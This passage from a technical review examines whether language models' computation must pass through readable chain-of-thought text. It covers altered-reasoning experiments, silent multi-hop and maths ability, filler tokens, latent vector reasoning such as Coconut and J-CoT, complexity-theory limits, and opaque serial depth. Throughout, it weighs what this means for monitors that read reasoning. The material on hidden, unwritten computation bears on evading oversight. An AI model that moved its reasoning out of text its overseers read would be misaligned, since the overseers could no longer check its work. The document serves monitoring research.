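Jia and Mu found that on easy tasks the model reaches the right answer whatever the altered step says. They conclude that written reasoning is decorative on these tasks, which goes further than their evidence. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B solves very few GSM8K problems when it answers directly, so it probably did not solve the problems silently when it recovered from altered steps in Jia and Mu's test. The test let it go on writing, so it could have redone the calculation in the new text. A model that recalculates in this way does not need the particular number that was altered, but it still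 depends on writing.

The low figures for the reasoning model fit von Recum's finding that such models check their work, but two problems weaken this evidence. Jia and Mu altered the numbered steps that the model writes after its main block of reasoning, so the correct results may already have appeared in that block. The model also scored only 38.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public tests, a gap that Jia and Mu attribute to how they selected each next token.

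They see two problems for monitoring. On easy tasks, an error in the text is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On hard tasks, the model may act on the error before a monitor can intervene. The second problem applies less to a monitor that reads the whole chain before anyone uses the answer, since the error would still be in the text.

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step. The best one predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the error. But pushing the activations along a single direction that a probe had found did not change the model's behaviour, so the probes do not explain what makes it follow an error.

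### Copying the last number

Small models' answers can seem to depend only on the last line of their working. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) took GSM8K problems that three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters had solved with written steps, altered the solutions, and made the models answer immediately. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Text given to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
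|---|---|---|---|
| Full correct solution | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Earlier numbers wrong, final answer correct | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Earlier numbers correct, final answer wrong | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Earlier numbers correct, text cut before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| No solution | 11% | 2% | 1% |

Gemma's scores are low throughout because the test format disrupted it. For the other two models, corrupting the earlier numbers made almost no difference as long as the correct answer remained. The models behaved similarly when they wrote freely. Their answers matched the last number in the chain 96–97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when those answers were wrong.

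This is compatible with the earlier steps having computed the number. In the pens problem, the working ends with 15 ÷ 3 = 5, and the model then writes "The answer is 5". It can copy the 5 without doing any arithmetic, as it should if it has moved the computation into the text. Changing 24 to 30 at this stage would not affect the answer, even if the model had needed 24 to work out 15 and then 5. To test whether it needed 24, the experimenter has to change that number before the model writes the later steps. Liu's experiment begins after those steps are complete, and the paper makes no claim about how the model produced them. Kudo and colleagues did test that stage and found that the values written earlier determined the later ones.

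A wrong final number did more harm than a missing one. With correct earlier steps and no final answer, Qwen got 40% right, often by doing the one remaining calculation. When the text also contained a wrong final answer, Qwen usually copied it, and its score fell to 8%. If a model like this writes correct steps and then a wrong answer, a reader can learn little from the steps about why it gave that answer.

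The models were more likely to copy a final number when the text presented it as the answer. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct answer, Qwen copied it 89% of the time if it was presented as the answer, 45% if it stood alone and 21% if it followed the word "Note". Larger models copied the wrong number less often. In a similar test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only 9.5% of the time, though it still depended heavily on the correct answer appearing in the text.

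### Shuffled and incomplete chains

Much larger models can also find an answer in badly damaged text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected chains that GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OLMo-3.1-32B had written for AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems with whole-number answers. They altered each chain and gave it back to the same model, followed by "Thus, the answer is".

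Shuffling the lines had almost no effect on accuracy. When the team shuffled all the words in each chain, the three models kept 62–90% accuracy. Shuffling the tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, reduced accuracy to 1–16%. The team also tried removing parts of the chain for GPT-OSS.

| Chain given to GPT-OSS-120B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 91.3% |
| All letters masked | 96.0% |
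| All letters removed and lines shuffled | 83.3% |
| Answer masked wherever it appears | 73.3% |
| Answer and all letters removed, and lines shuffled | 46.7% |
| All digits masked | 0% |
| No chain | 4.0% |

A simple explanation for most of these results is that the answer was still in the text, often several times. In an example from the paper, the model repeatedly states the answer, 70, while checking its work, so many copies remain after the lines are shuffled. But GPT-OSS did not just pick the most frequent answer. Its accuracy stayed at 91.3% when Chen and colleagues added a false answer three times as often as the true one appeared.

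Masking the answer gives more evidence about intermediate results. In the same example, masking 70 leaves "21+49", so the model needs only one addition to recover the answer. GPT-OSS still got 73.3% of answers right in this condition, which suggests that it can use other numbers in a chain when the final one is missing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models might be able to generate reasoning steps in parallel, since they don't need to read them in order. They acknowledge that their experiments do not test this; every chain was complete before it was shuffled. In the pens problem, a model can read "24 − 9 = 15" and "4 × 6 = 24" in either order, but it has to calculate 24 before it can write the subtraction. Order mattered more for programming problems, where shuffling the lines lowered OLMo's score from 55.9% to 46.3%.

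Removing the chain had very different effects on different tasks. On the competition maths problems, the three models got 0–4% right when they had to answer at once. When DeepSeek was free to write before answering, it reached 46% because it solved some problems again in its reply, so this kind of test works only if the experimenter prevents new reasoning. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options, the models scored 58–79% with a chain and 36–47% without one, which is still above the 25% expected from guessing.

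## What models can compute without writing anything down

The more a model can compute without writing anything down, the less of its computation has to appear in text. Chen and colleagues' models could solve almost no competition maths problems without a chain of thought. A model that could solve the same problems without one might still write out steps, but it wouldn't need to. Models have become much better at working without written steps since 2024, and the largest jump came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

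### Combining facts in one pass

Early tests mostly used two-hop questions, in which the model needs one fact to look up another. To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it has to find the year and then the host. Anthropic's question about the animal that spins webs has the same form.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. It may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same documents, or guessed a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first name and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*,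 2024). The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

One possible reason is that the second lookup has to happen in higher layers than the first, and brief training on an invented fact may not store a copy of it in those layers.

By early 2026, the best models could often combine real facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He designed the set so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The Opus and Gemini scores below come from runs with meaningless filler text after the question, which helped both models.

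| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn that model's reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked a response wrong if it contained reasoning, but there is a small chance that the model did some reasoning he couldn't see.

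Each step that depends on an earlier result sharply lowers a model's accuracy. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, they got 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can look up both facts at the same time, but it has to finish the addition before it can look up the element.

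Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables that listed every fact it might need, so that it only had to match text. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from finding facts in memory rather than from following a chain of references.

### How long a problem a model can solve silently

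In late 2025, Greenblatt tested how well models solve maths problems without writing out their reasoning, using 907 mostly easy problems from school competitions. He avoided better-known collections because Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on them without written reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggested it had memorised answers. On his own set, Opus 4.5 scored 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

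To express this in human working time, he had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME competition. When the prompt repeated each question five times, the model solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes without writing out any reasoning. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This one depends on a model's estimates of human speed, since nobody timed any students.

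According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, from the same month, covers 37 benchmarks and shows how uncertain a single figure is. The usual method fits a curve to the results:

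p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a k of 0.276. The curve is very flat, with success falling from 80% at one minute to 50% at 2.5 hours, so a small change in accuracy can move the horizon by hours.

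Astra had scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the collection contained few long tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 minutes to one hour. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks longer than two hours. This is a good objection because the assumed failures largely determine the upper end of the interval.

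The estimated horizon for competition maths, calculated without invented data, was about 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41 minutes), which agrees with the institute's figure. Both estimates would be too high if Astra had seen competition problems of this kind in training.

### Longer chains of facts in GPT-6 Astra

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani describes making up new problems because he suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems. He told Astra and Sol to give the answer as their first token and confirmed that neither had used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions requires the model to identify, in order, a capital city's airport, the inventor it is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The questions in this group differ in how they identify the capital.

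| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Astra's score fell from 62% to 20% when it also had to recall Einstein's birthplace. That fact is well known, so the length of the chain is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the fact. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal, with 24 prompts, and the model may have been able to skip a step in some of them, but it is still good evidence that memorised answers don't explain the whole improvement.

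It also shows that a time horizon is a poor measure of the number of steps. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts would need under two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong, far less than the half hour suggested by its maths score. A competition problem may take a student 30 minutes because the student tries several wrong methods first, while a model that recognises the right method may need only a few steps.

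The cause of the jump is unclear. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra is a looped transformer, the design that Wang and Reid studied in smaller models. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that the loop probably runs through the layers before each output token and does not carry a hidden state from one token to the next. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, points out that such a loop adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would, but doesn't suppress written reasoning.

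OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to the loop. Subramani finds this unconvincing because general intelligence doesn't explain how a model fits more dependent lookups into one pass. He suggests looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. A model that finds Ulm halfway up the network could then use the early layers again to look up the river. This would also explain why Astra gained so much even though, by his account, its longest silent computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI could test the idea by running Astra with fewer loops, if it still worked normally that way.

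### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Models can also do more computation without writing anything down if the prompt is longer, even when the extra text is meaningless. An experimenter can add filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The model runs all its layers at each of these tokens, which gives it more positions to compute in before it answers. It could look up one fact at one position and another at the next, then combine them through attention.

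But the experimenter chose the filler in advance, so nothing the model computes in its last layer can return to the first layer as text. Filler lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't allow a longer series of dependent steps, and it gives a reader no new step to inspect. Repeating the question works in a similar way. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the model processes the opening numbers in the first copy without access to the rest of the question. When it processes those numbers again in the second copy, it can use the whole question.

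Filler text did not help the models that Wei and Lanham tested in 2022 and 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that models could learn to use it, but only with special training on a narrow algorithmic task. Greenblatt found that many newer models benefit without this training. Counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score on his maths problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the question worked about as well. The model also improved when told that the filler was a distraction that would help it forget the problem, so it wasn't just responding to encouragement.

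The gains were larger on multi-hop facts. Greenblatt reports that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Parallel work can help with a serial problem, for instance by making each lookup more reliable, but it can't replace a missing step.

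Astra gains more from filler on maths than Opus 4.5 did. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, adding ten tokens of counting raised its score on competition problems by 2.1 percentage points, 100 tokens raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4, from 77.1% to about 89.5%. Using 1,000 tokens did no better than 500. Filler had much less effect on science questions, and on one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points.

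These results complicate the old argument that written reasoning helps because of its content rather than the extra passes. With Opus 4.5, filler accounts for about 6 of the 46 points that written reasoning adds on Greenblatt's problems, so the content of the steps still matters most. For Astra on the same kind of problem, the extra passes may account for more than half of whatever writing adds, because its silent score is within 23 points of 100%.

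### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can carry out a longer series of steps without text if its designers let it feed vectors back into itself. Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Coconut, in 2024. Coconut uses the final vector of each pass as the next input instead of turning it into a token. A result from the last layer can then reach the first layer of the next pass without appearing in the text, which isn't possible with filler tokens.

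Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps. At each stage, the trainers replace one written step with a vector, called a latent token, until no written steps remain. In theory, a vector could represent several possibilities, while a word would commit the model to one. Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut explored several paths at once on logic puzzles.

Later tests cast doubt on that account. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models to use Coconut and a related method, CODI, and then cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. On ProsQA, one of these sets, a GPT-2 model had scored 98.0% with Coconut and 76.0% when trained to answer directly. But this gap disappeared when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models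 on the same data for both ways of answering, so the advantage had come from the training rather than the extra computation.

On school-level maths problems, the models did use their latent tokens, but Coconut scored well below written reasoning. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 30.1% with direct answers, 35.7% with Coconut, 56.0% with CODI and 59.4% with written steps.

#### J-CoT

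Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, built a method that falls between words and unrestricted vectors. It uses Anthropic's J-lens to decide what passes from one round of reasoning to the next. In their main tests, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 36 layers, it works like this:

1. Add eight extra positions after the question. The model never turns them into words.
2. Run the model up to layer 28, then describe the activation at each extra position as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. The method favours sums with few vectors and allows no negative weights.
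3. Rebuild the sum from the layer-12 vectors for the same words and add it to the activations at layer 12.
4. Repeat for up to eight rounds, or until the weights barely change, and then let the model answer.

Both versions start from a model the team had already trained on step-by-step solutions. One needs no further training, while the other learns how strongly to read the previous round's weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

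| Benchmark | Written reasoning | Coconut | J-CoT, untrained | J-CoT, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.6 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 34.2 | 33.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 45.8 | 45.0 | 47.9 | 50.2 |

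Wu and colleagues limited the written version to about the same amount of sequential computation as J-CoT and did not measure how well a long written chain would do. Their scores therefore compare the methods' efficiency and don't show that vectors can replace long written reasoning. On AIME 2024, the trained version's lead is one problem out of 30.

The rounds also contributed less than one might expect from the design. J-CoT averaged 53.9% across four benchmarks, and 49.5% when it couldn't read the previous round's weights. One of the four was ProsQA, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models could solve without latent reasoning.

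### Reading latent tokens

Researchers can sometimes read a model's computation even when the model doesn't write it out as text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent token into the ten vocabulary words it most resembled, then searched these lists for a known correct solution. They worked backwards from the answer and required the numbers in each calculation to appear before its result.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The latent tokens of a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut gave 30, then 40, then 70, as a written solution would. Across the models, the search found a correct solution in 65–93% of the maths problems the models had solved. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search only on maths problems, because the latent tokens had made so little difference on the logic puzzles. They also searched for solutions to unrelated problems,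 to check that long lists of numbers didn't produce matches by chance.

A monitor usually won't have the correct solution to search for, so a second method proposes steps that a latent token might contain, changes the question, and checks whether the token changes as the proposed step predicts. This produced a verified solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. A reader would therefore learn less about the wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful, although the lack of a readable solution could itself be a warning that the answer is wrong.

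The models were tiny by current standards, had six latent tokens each, and had learned from written solutions. Those conditions favour readable steps, since each vector learned to stand in for a sentence or an equation. Training that rewarded only the final answer would do less to keep the vectors in that form. J-CoT's weights are easier to label because each belongs to a vocabulary word, but Wu and colleagues caution that the words are not a written explanation and may not stand for complete concepts.

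### Where the gap is closing

In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between silent and written performance was far larger on maths than on multiple-choice science questions. The best models have since improved at most kinds of silent work, though not equally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives these scores without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
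|---|---|---|
| School-level maths problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

There are no matching scores for Astra with written reasoning, but since no score can exceed 100%, writing could add at most 3 points on the school-level problems and 23 on competition maths. It added 46 points on competition maths for Opus 4.5, so the gain from writing there has at least halved within a year, unless contamination explains much of Astra's score. Anthropic's ablation experiment also used school-level problems, and a model like Astra would rarely have to write out the steps to solve them, even if it usually did.

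Any gap between written and silent scores on a fixed set of problems will close eventually, because the written score will reach its maximum. Harder problems can reopen the gap. Sudoku and KenKen require a series of deductions in which one filled square determines the next, and Astra has improved much less on these than on chess. Strong chess players can often see a good move without working through every reply, so Astra's silent chess score may depend more on recognising patterns than on long calculation.

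## Why long computations have to pass through the text

The best models can do more and more without writing anything, but their architecture still limits them. An ordinary transformer can't fit a computation with enough dependent steps between one token and the next, so it has to write part of the computation down. Complexity theorists have proved theorems that formalize this argument, and researchers at Google DeepMind have defined a way to calculate the limit for a given design.

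### The path from the prompt to the next token

When a model with 96 layers reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, its activations form 1,000 columns, one for each token, each 96 layers high. Information can move up its own column, or attention can carry it to a later one, and either way it goes up a layer. Every route to the next token therefore goes through the same 96 layers, however many columns it crosses.

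This limits how a model can use results left in the activations at earlier positions. If a 96-layer model finishes half of a calculation at layer 90 of one position, later positions have only six layers left for the other half, unless the model writes the intermediate result as a token.

A calculation of 500 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, would take the model at least six passes if each layer could do one step. The model would have to write at least five tokens before its answer. It would probably need many more, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, which may not be enough for the next pass to continue the calculation.

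But many tasks that look like long chains of dependent steps can be done in fewer steps. A person adding 500 numbers one at a time takes 499 steps, each depending on the one before. A machine can add all the pairs at once, then pair up the results and repeat, finishing in nine rounds. Whether a model has to write out intermediate steps depends on whether the task has a shortcut like this.

### Shallow circuits and written steps

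Complexity theorists study shortcuts of this kind with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that passes bits forward without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time the circuit takes if gates run in parallel whenever possible.

The most relevant class is TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of the same fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. A transformer has a similar structure, with a fixed number of very wide layers and attention that combines many positions at once. The blog Computational Complexity (2025), by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes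 TC0 as the usual rough model for neural networks in general.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers directly can only solve problems in TC0. Their next paper on the question, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows how this limit changes with the number of tokens the model writes before answering, for an input of length n.

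| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, a class not much larger than TC0 |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

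The general result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left half means that if a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens and then the answer. The right half means that a computer with roughly t(n) units of memory can solve anything that such a transformer can.

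To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal had the transformer write one token for each step of the machine. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that records a write there.

The proof of the right half bears on whether the text or the stored activations carry a computation. In the proof, the computer keeps only the tokens. For each new token, it runs the transformer over the whole text again and then clears its working memory, which works because the text determines every activation. The activation at "24" in the pens problem may hold more than the printed number, but one pass over the text can reproduce all of it. Storing activations saves the model from recomputing them but doesn't give it a longer chain of reasoning.

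Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result using circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, each of which is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the next gate's two inputs, and the feed-forward network combines them. Li, Liu and colleagues describe writing a token as resetting the depth of a result to zero, because the result re-enters the model at the first layer.

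A very short chain adds little. If each token is one bit and the model writes log₂ n of them, only n different texts are possible. A shallow circuit can try all n at once and keep the consistent one, so it doesn't need to generate the tokens one at a time.

#### What the theorems assume

Both papers simplify the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. For the left half of their result, they also assume that each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and can't read the current position, and that the model uses a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these extra assumptions.

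Li and colleagues mostly keep the precision fixed, which they consider more realistic. This puts direct answering in an even smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Unlike real models, theirs can use a different set of weights for each input length. When precision grows, they prove the TC0 limit only for fixed-point numbers. They leave open whether it holds for the floating-point numbers that real models use, when rounding happens after every addition.

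Results in this field are sensitive to choices such as the type of attention, the position encoding and the precision, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out. But the overall picture has been stable. Essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview from August.

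The limit on direct answering applies to any weights that training could produce, but the results about written steps show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. So the theory is better at showing that direct answering is not enough for some problems than at predicting how well a trained model will use its text.

### Composing a long list of permutations

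Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with the problem of finding the final order of five objects after following a list of instructions for rearranging them. Here is a short version.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Swap the first and second | B A C D E |
| 2. Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| 3. Swap the second and fourth | E C A B D |
| 4. Reverse the order | D B A C E |

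A model that writes the order on a new line after each instruction needs only the latest order and the next instruction to continue. This method works for a list of any length.

To answer directly, the model needs a shortcut, such as combining neighbouring instructions before the order of the objects they apply to has been worked out. Instructions 3 and 4 together swap the first and last objects, whatever those are. By combining instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, the model can process 1,000 instructions in ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same, so this method fails on a long enough list.

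A better shortcut probably doesn't exist. In 1986, David Barrington proved that with five objects this problem is as hard as any in NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. If circuits of fixed depth could solve this problem, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and complexity theorists widely believe they are different.

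Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the problem. The models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. As a control, the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders but never gave those predictions back to them as input. Although these models had the same extra teaching, they did much worse, especially when they had few layers, so the benefit came from reading the results back. Shallow control models could handle lists of moderate length on a problem that is in TC0, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7.

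The permutation problem shows that written steps add power, but a large model is unlikely to run out of layers on it. If each round of pairing took three layers, a 96-layer model could do 32 rounds, enough for more than four billion instructions. However, a model might never learn this method in training.

The layer limit should matter much more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind. One example, which Li and colleagues tested, is working out the output of an arbitrary circuit gate by gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another, planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve the general version of that problem.

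### Whether the conjectures are still open

Nobody has proved the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, and it could turn out to be false. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

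In November, both companies' systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. Aaronson's confidence rose to 96%. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the result shows that circuits that add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix.

Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1. The first is a faster algorithm for a much harder problem, and the second concerns a different kind of circuit. Before these results, researchers were far from an answer. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems last checked in August 2026, describes an algorithm that would show that TC0 doesn't contain NQP, a very large class that includes all of NC1 and P. Nobody had found that algorithm, and proving that a problem as easy as composing permutations lies outside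 TC0 should be even harder.

If someone proved that TC0 and NC1 were the same, the permutation example would fail, but the main conclusion would still hold as long as TC0 is smaller than P, which is a safer assumption. In the fixed-precision setting, the conclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long string of bits contains an even number of 1s. A transformer can do this if it writes a running tally.

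The P versus NP question matters only for the limits of what written steps can do. If P and NP are different, no chain of polynomial length can solve every case of the hardest problems in NP. The question was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer without limit. Developers need to compare actual models, and counting layers is a crude way to do this because designers disagree about what a layer is. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure they call opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable. It works like this:

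1. Treat the model's entire run, including every pass, as one large circuit. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number.
2. Mark the points in the circuit that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens.
3. For each readable point, find the longest path that leads to it from earlier readable points without passing through another one. The largest of these lengths is the model's opaque serial depth.

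The same function can have many circuits, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size can't grow faster than a polynomial in the model's number of parameters. Without this restriction, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for any model.

Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Adding k numbers in pairs takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply its activation function. The second takes 4, because it also has to add four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output takes 3, one to multiply and two to add, for a total depth of 9.

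They did the same by hand for the Gemma 3 models, Google's open-weight family. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the depth of the computation. Doubling the length adds 20 to the depth of the largest model, because attention only has more numbers to add up.

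The team also released a program that calculates the bound from a model's code in seconds, rather than the hours it takes by hand. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways to simplify the circuit. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token goes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. That model has about 11 billion parameters active at a time, and the program gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth than ordinary ones.

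The comparison is uneven because their model had only 28 layers and they measured it on 512 tokens. The short text makes little difference, but the number of layers matters a lot. Gemma 3 1B is a closer match, with 26 layers, and the program calculates its depth as 5,728. The mixture-of-experts model is still shallower, but by much less.

#### Why the bound is not a measure of reasoning

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable, so all these figures are upper bounds, and someone may find a shallower circuit for the same model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a similar definition and got a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the Google DeepMind figure. It did this by packing two of the model's 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value, merging successive operations into single gates and running some calculations in parallel.

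Even the exact minimum would only show what the architecture allows. Adding up 1,152 products takes about ten rounds just to compute one number within one layer, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean that Gemma 3 1B can follow 4,490 steps of an argument. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, manages roughly four or five dependent lookups before its accuracy drops.

The bound is therefore useful mainly for identifying tasks that a model can't do without writing something, because they need a longer computation than the bound allows. It doesn't show whether the model can silently do a task that needs a shorter one. The bound also helps compare designs, because a change that multiplies it by a thousand matters far more than any uncertainty about how to count gates.

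### Designs that escape the limit

The argument fails if information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones without becoming text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how fast the depth grows in several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the activation vectors and K the number of hidden reasoning steps. The table omits constant factors.

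| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Vectors fed back as input | K L (log T + log D) |
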